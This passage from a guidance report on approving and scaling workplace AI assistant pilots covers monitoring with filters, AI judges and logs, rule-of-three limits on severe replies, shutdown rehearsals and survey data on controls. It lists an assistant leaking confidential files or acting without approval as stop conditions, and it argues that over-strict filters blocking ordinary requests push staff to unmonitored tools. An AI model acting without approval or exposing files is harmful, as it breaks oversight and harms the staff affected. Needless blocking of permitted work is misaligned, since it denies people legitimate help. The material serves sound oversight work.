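Despite their different legal force, these texts ask for similar things.

| Expectation | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Clear responsibility for the system | AI Act (high-risk uses), NIST's Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, US banking guidance, MAS guidelines |
| Testing before use | NIST's Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, US banking guidance; in the AI Act, mainly a duty of providers of high-risk systems |
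| Monitoring during use | AI Act (high-risk uses), NIST's Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, US banking guidance, Singapore handbook |
| A way to report and handle problems | AI Act (high-risk uses), NIST's Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore handbook |
| Control of risks from suppliers | NIST's Profile, ISO/IEC 42001, US banking guidance, MAS guidelines |
| More effort where the risk is greater | AI Act, US banking guidance, MAS guidelines, Singapore handbook |

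The monitoring row is the easiest for pilot teams to neglect, because approval meetings tend to focus on pre-launch results. The supplier row matters for any pilot that uses a hosted model.

None of these texts sets a maximum share of toxic replies, a maximum miss rate for a filter, a minimum number of tests or a level of drift at which a pilot must stop. The AI Act's six-month period for keeping logs is the only figure that a pilot team could put directly into its plan, and it applies only to high-risk uses. It may also conflict with a promise to staff to delete conversations after 30 days, so the team should settle the retention period before it writes the privacy notice.

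There are good reasons for the lack of numerical limits. How to monitor a system depends on its particular use, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier in itself. A limit of one toxic reply in 1,000 would also mean little unless every company defined toxicity the same way and measured it with equally accurate filters. Without a set number, however, a company can choose whatever limit its assistant already meets. An approver can prevent this by setting the limit in writing before anyone runs the tests and having someone outside the pilot team agree to it.

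## Judging whether a pilot's safeguards are sufficient

Nobody can show that an assistant is safe for every user and every purpose. A pilot's safeguards are sufficient if good evidence supports a claim about a stated use, a stated number of users and a stated level of harm. An approver might be asked to accept this one:

"Over the next 60 working days, 2,000 office staff will use the assistant to draft text and ask questions about company documents, and no more than 50 severe replies will reach them."

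A severe reply here is one at level 3 of the content policy, such as a slur or a threat. The figure of 50 is a choice the company should make before it sees any results.

The evidence also has to come from a check that could have shown the claim to be false. Reading 20 replies and finding nothing wrong hardly qualifies, because if one reply in 1,000 had a severe problem, the reader would have only a 2% chance of finding one. A weekly test with no alarm limit doesn't qualify either, because no result would count as a failure. Badagi and colleagues argue that tests cannot certify an AI system as correct but can establish limits beyond which nobody should deploy it. Good results over several weeks are much stronger evidence than a single pass.

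### What an approver should ask

| Question | Good answer | Weak answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the assistant not say? | A written policy, with examples that two reviewers labelled the same way | The supplier's standard list of harms | "It knows what's inappropriate" |
| How often is the filter wrong on our own messages? | Both error rates for each category and language, with the number of messages tested | The supplier's error rates | "Nobody has complained" |
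| How did the whole assistant do in tests? | Results for each kind of test, run in the staff's chat window with real documents | A demonstration, or tests of the model alone | "It's a leading model" |
| What is the baseline? | Saved replies and settings from two runs of the approved version | Scores without the replies | "We'd notice a change" |
| What result triggers an investigation? | Written limits, set before the results came in | A dashboard that somebody looks at | "We'd use our judgement" |
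| How quickly can you switch it off? | The time taken in a recent rehearsal, and two people who can do it | A written procedure | "The supplier would handle it" |
| Who is responsible? | One named person with the authority to stop the pilot, and a deputy | A committee | "IT" |

A weak answer may be acceptable for a few weeks in a small, low-risk pilot, but an unanswered question should delay approval, because most such gaps take only days to fill.

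The approver can check the answers in about an hour, for example by picking a flagged reply from last month and asking to see the full input, the filter's score, the reviewer's label and what happened next. If the team needs three days to put this together, it will be just as slow in an incident. The approver can also ask for a test that the assistant failed, because a team that has never recorded a failure has probably been running easy tests.

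McKinsey, which sells advice on responsible AI, scored about 500 organisations on how well developed their responsible-AI practices were, using a four-level scale (*State of AI trust in 2026*, 2026). Organisations with clear ownership averaged 2.6, and those without it averaged 1.8. The gap does not show that appointing an owner improves practices, because well-run organisations probably have both.

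### From 200 staff to 20,000

Suppose 200 staff each make 5 requests a day for 60 working days. They receive 60,000 replies, and nobody knows of a severe failure among them. The company now wants to offer the assistant to 20,000 staff, who would receive 25 million replies a year.

The absence of known severe failures is stronger evidence of safety when more replies have been checked. If all the checked replies were clean, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number checked.

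| Replies checked | Reading time at 25 an hour | Upper limit on failure rate | Severe replies a year that the check cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 40 hours | 0.3% | 75,000 |
| 3,000 at random | 120 hours | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| All 60,000, reliably | 2,400 hours | 0.005% | 1,250 |

The true number could be zero, and 75,000 is not a forecast, but anyone who approves the full rollout after checking 1,000 replies accepts the risk that the number is that high. The same check cannot rule out about 180 severe replies during the pilot.

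Even with a perfect check, the limit would be 1,250 a year, because the pilot is too small to establish a lower one. Reducing it to 100 a year would take 750,000 clean replies, or three years of use by 200 staff.

As in the tests before launch, each use needs its own limit. For 600 summaries of grievances among the 60,000 replies, the limit would be 0.5% even if somebody read all 600.

### The cheapest way to narrow the limit

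An AI judge can score all 60,000 replies so that the team reads only the ones it flags. The judge must be different from the live filter, because every reply that reached staff had already passed that filter.

Suppose the judge flags 2% of the replies and is known to catch 80% of severe ones. Reviewers read the 1,200 flagged replies in 48 hours and find nothing severe. The check is then worth 0.8 × 60,000 = 48,000 reliable readings, so

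upper limit = 3 ÷ 48,000 = 0.00625%, or about 1,560 severe replies a year in the full rollout.

That takes eight hours more than reading 1,000 replies at random, and the limit is 48 times lower.

The result depends heavily on the judge's 80% catch rate. If the judge catches only 40%, the limit doubles. To measure the rate, the team can mix known severe replies into a copy of the log and count how many the judge flags. These should be replies that the live filter lets through, since the log contains no others. If the judge never recognises some kind of harm, such as politely worded contempt for part-time workers, the calculation does not apply to that harm. The team should therefore also read the 1,000 random replies, which brings the total to 88 hours.

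Correcting a judge's score for its known error rates can take more human labels than having people check a random sample of answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out when the correction takes fewer. In its tests, eight models judged one another's answers to exam questions, which gave 56 pairs of model and judge. The correction saved human labels for only 6 pairs on a text benchmark and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet relying on it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

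Rare failures make the correction even less practical. If one reply in 1,000 is severe, Choi and colleagues' formula implies that correcting the example judge's score would take about 32 times as many human labels as reading replies at random. Nearly everything the judge flags is then a false alarm, so even a small uncertainty about its false-alarm rate is large relative to the failure rate being estimated. Lee and colleagues therefore advise using more of the human labels on acceptable answers when a judge rates most answers acceptable.

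Running sensitive prompts many times can also reveal risks that a small pilot misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful answer, instead of recording a single pass or fail. They found that the highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows, so a line fitted through the top ten can be extended to a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

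Those forecasts were about subjects such as dangerous chemicals, and the method seems to work less well for toxicity. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied this kind of forecast to toxic prompts from real chatbot conversations, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A pilot team can use repeated runs to find its most dangerous prompts, but should not treat the forecast as an upper limit.

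### Stop, extend or expand

The company should write its decision rules before the pilot starts.

| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Stop | A severe reply leaves the company, the assistant takes an action that nobody approved, the same severe fault returns after a fix, or the shutdown fails |
| Extend at the same size | The upper limit is still too high, the team has just fixed a severe fault, or the model or main use changed during the pilot |
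| Expand | The evidence meets the limit for the next stage, every question has a good answer, the tests cover the new users' languages and uses, and reviewers have time for the extra flags |

Extending a pilot requires an end date and a note of what evidence is missing. Without them, the pilot can become a permanent service that nobody approved.

In the worked example, the company expands the pilot only if the evidence rules out more than 50 severe replies in the next 60-day stage. A stage with 2,000 staff would produce 600,000 replies. After the random check alone, the upper limit on severe replies for that stage is 1,800, so the pilot would have to stay at 200 staff. After the check with the AI judge, the upper limit is about 38, so the company can expand to 2,000. It cannot yet expand to 20,000, because the upper limit for that stage would be 375.

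If the larger stage is equally clean and the team checks it in the same way, the limit for 20,000 staff also falls to about 38. The team would need to read about 12,000 flagged replies, which would take 480 hours, so it should try to reduce the judge's false alarms first.

If the reviewers had found one severe reply in the original 60,000, the limit for 2,000 staff would have risen to about 59, and the team would have decided to extend the pilot. After fixing the cause, the team should count only replies produced after the fix, because the earlier ones came from a different version of the assistant.

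The limit of 50 applies to failures that the evidence cannot rule out. It does not allow the team to ignore one that it knows about. Some faults should prevent expansion until the team has fixed them, however good the average results are:

- The assistant showed somebody a confidential file that they had no right to see.
- It threatened a real person or made a sexual remark about one.
- It acted without the approval it needed.
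- It protects one group of staff much less well than the rest.
- The filter or the log stopped working and nobody noticed.

An average lets convenience for some people offset harm to another, but ten thousand good answers about leave don't help an employee whose sickness record a colleague has read. Averages can also hide poor service to one group. If a filter misses 10% of harmful messages in English and 60% in Polish, and nine-tenths of the harmful messages are in English, its overall miss rate is only 15%. A broken filter or log is a different problem because it may invalidate the results used to calculate the average.

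### Evidence that reassures more than it should

A supplier's certificate shows how the supplier manages AI, and a benchmark score shows how a model did on questions someone else wrote. Badagi and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to choose a model and tests in the company's own field to decide whether the product is ready. In their example, the top model on a coding benchmark might still repeatedly break a financial company's formatting rules.

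A lack of user reports is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises a global study of 48,000 people, in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI and 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Someone who hides ordinary use is unlikely to report an embarrassing reply. If only one person in ten would report a severe reply, there would be a 5% chance of no reports even if the pilot produced 28 severe replies. With severe replies at that rate, the full rollout would produce nearly 12,000 a year.

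Volunteers may not resemble later users. They tend to be keen and forgiving, and they may write better prompts. The sample is also only 200 people, however many replies they receive. If none of them uses the assistant in a way that produces severe replies, then by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of similar staff still might, or 300 people out of 20,000. Staff who did not volunteer may not be similar, so that limit could be too low. The team could invite 50 randomly chosen people from other departments to join for the final month, then compare their topics and flags with the volunteers'. Jones and colleagues add that trial data cannot account for changes in use over time.

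Written controls can fail the first time somebody needs them. The procedure may name a person who has left, or the off switch may disable the chat window but not the phone app. The only good test is a rehearsal on an ordinary working day, timed from the first report to the last reply. The result needs reconsidering at each stage, because a shutdown that takes two hours would let through about 250 replies in the pilot, at about 125 an hour, and 25,000 in the full rollout, at 12,500 an hour.

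### What organisations have in place

Industry surveys give a rough picture of current practice, though each surveyor or sponsor has an interest in the results. ISACA (2026), a professional association that trains and certifies auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people in such roles. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) covers 113 heads of information security, and IANS sells security advice. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) covers 950 senior business leaders, to whom the firm sells advisory services. Pacific AI, which works in AI governance, sponsored Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), which had 351 respondents.

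| Survey | Have an AI policy | Have working or tested controls |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA | 38% | 12% have a documented shutdown process and test it regularly |
| IANS | 66% | 31% log prompts, 16% carry out adversarial tests, 15% filter output |
| Grant Thornton | Not given | 20% have a tested plan for AI incidents |
| Gradient Flow | 75% | 54% have an incident playbook, 48% monitor systems in use |

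The policy figures vary so much partly because the survey questions differed. ISACA counted only formal, comprehensive policies, while Gradient Flow counted any policy on permitted uses. But policies are more common than the controls needed to enforce them in all three surveys that give figures for both.

ISACA's 12% may be too low, because 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. That is worrying in itself, since auditors and security staff are the people most likely to know. More than half (56%) did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident.

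The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) has the best sample because, unlike most industry polls, it chose its participants by random sampling. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and that 24% of those had security practices for managing its risks. The share may be higher among actual users, since some of these businesses were only considering AI. The question was also about cyber security, not abusive replies.

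Grant Thornton found that 7% of organisations still piloting AI were very confident of passing an independent audit within 90 days, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. Its report describes the two groups as the same organisations at different stages, but Grant Thornton surveyed them only once and audited none of them. The gap might mean that safeguards improve with experience, that careful organisations are more likely to reach full integration, or that people become more confident after a large investment.

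Only about 8% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI incident. So few organisations log prompts or filter output that the low count may just mean few are looking for incidents. DSIT and the Home Office similarly warn that their figures for security breaches include only those that organisations noticed and were willing to report.

### Whether heavy safeguards suit a low-risk pilot

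Many managers would say that most of this effort is wasted on an assistant that answers questions about leave, and that it could do harm. A slow tool that keeps blocking ordinary requests gives staff a reason to use a public chatbot, where the company has no filter, log or contract and may lose control of its information. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot.

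Use of unapproved AI tools is common. In a survey of 2,000 British and American employees by the security company BlackFog, 49% used AI tools that their employer had not approved, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports from the same research that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* describes an American survey by Cybernews in which 59% used unapproved tools, and says that approved tools commonly fall short of what employees need. According to Grant Thornton, central review bodies can become overwhelmed and slow the business down without reducing risk.

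A strict filter could increase the number of severe replies staff see if its false alarms drove them to other tools. Suppose one unfiltered reply in 10,000 is severe and the filter catches 80% of those. Of the pilot's 60,000 replies, about 1.2 severe ones would reach staff, instead of 6 without the filter. If false alarms drove a fifth of the requests to an unfiltered public tool, the expected number would rise to about 2.2, and more than half of those would be invisible to the company. Public chatbots have their own safeguards, so the increase might be smaller, but the pilot's figures would still understate how many severe replies staff received.

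This argument is weakest in assuming that lighter safeguards would bring people back. Gartner (2026) found that 88% of employees who had access to their company's AI also used personal AI tools for work, often to save time. These people already had an approved tool, so its safeguards may not be the main reason they look elsewhere. BlackFog's 63% is a reason to provide an approved tool, but it does not show that the tool should have fewer controls. None of these surveys compares companies with strict filters to those with lenient ones, so the effect of strictness is plausible but unmeasured.

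Haste may also be a more common problem than excessive caution. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% of respondents named pressure to release products quickly as an obstacle to governing AI well, the most common answer.

The critics are right that blocks, warnings and compulsory approvals interrupt staff and take up their time whenever they are triggered, and a low-risk pilot should keep them to a minimum. Logging, random checks, weekly test runs and a rehearsed shutdown hardly affect users. In the worked example, the reading took 88 hours over three months, which is modest for a company that hopes to give the tool to 20,000 people.

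A smaller trial needs fewer safeguards. If 20 people use the assistant for two weeks to ask about leave, reading 100 of its 1,000 replies takes four hours. That review, the supplier's default filter, a named owner and a working off switch are probably enough to continue the trial for another month, but not to expand it. The team should also check whether staff have started using the assistant for anything riskier.
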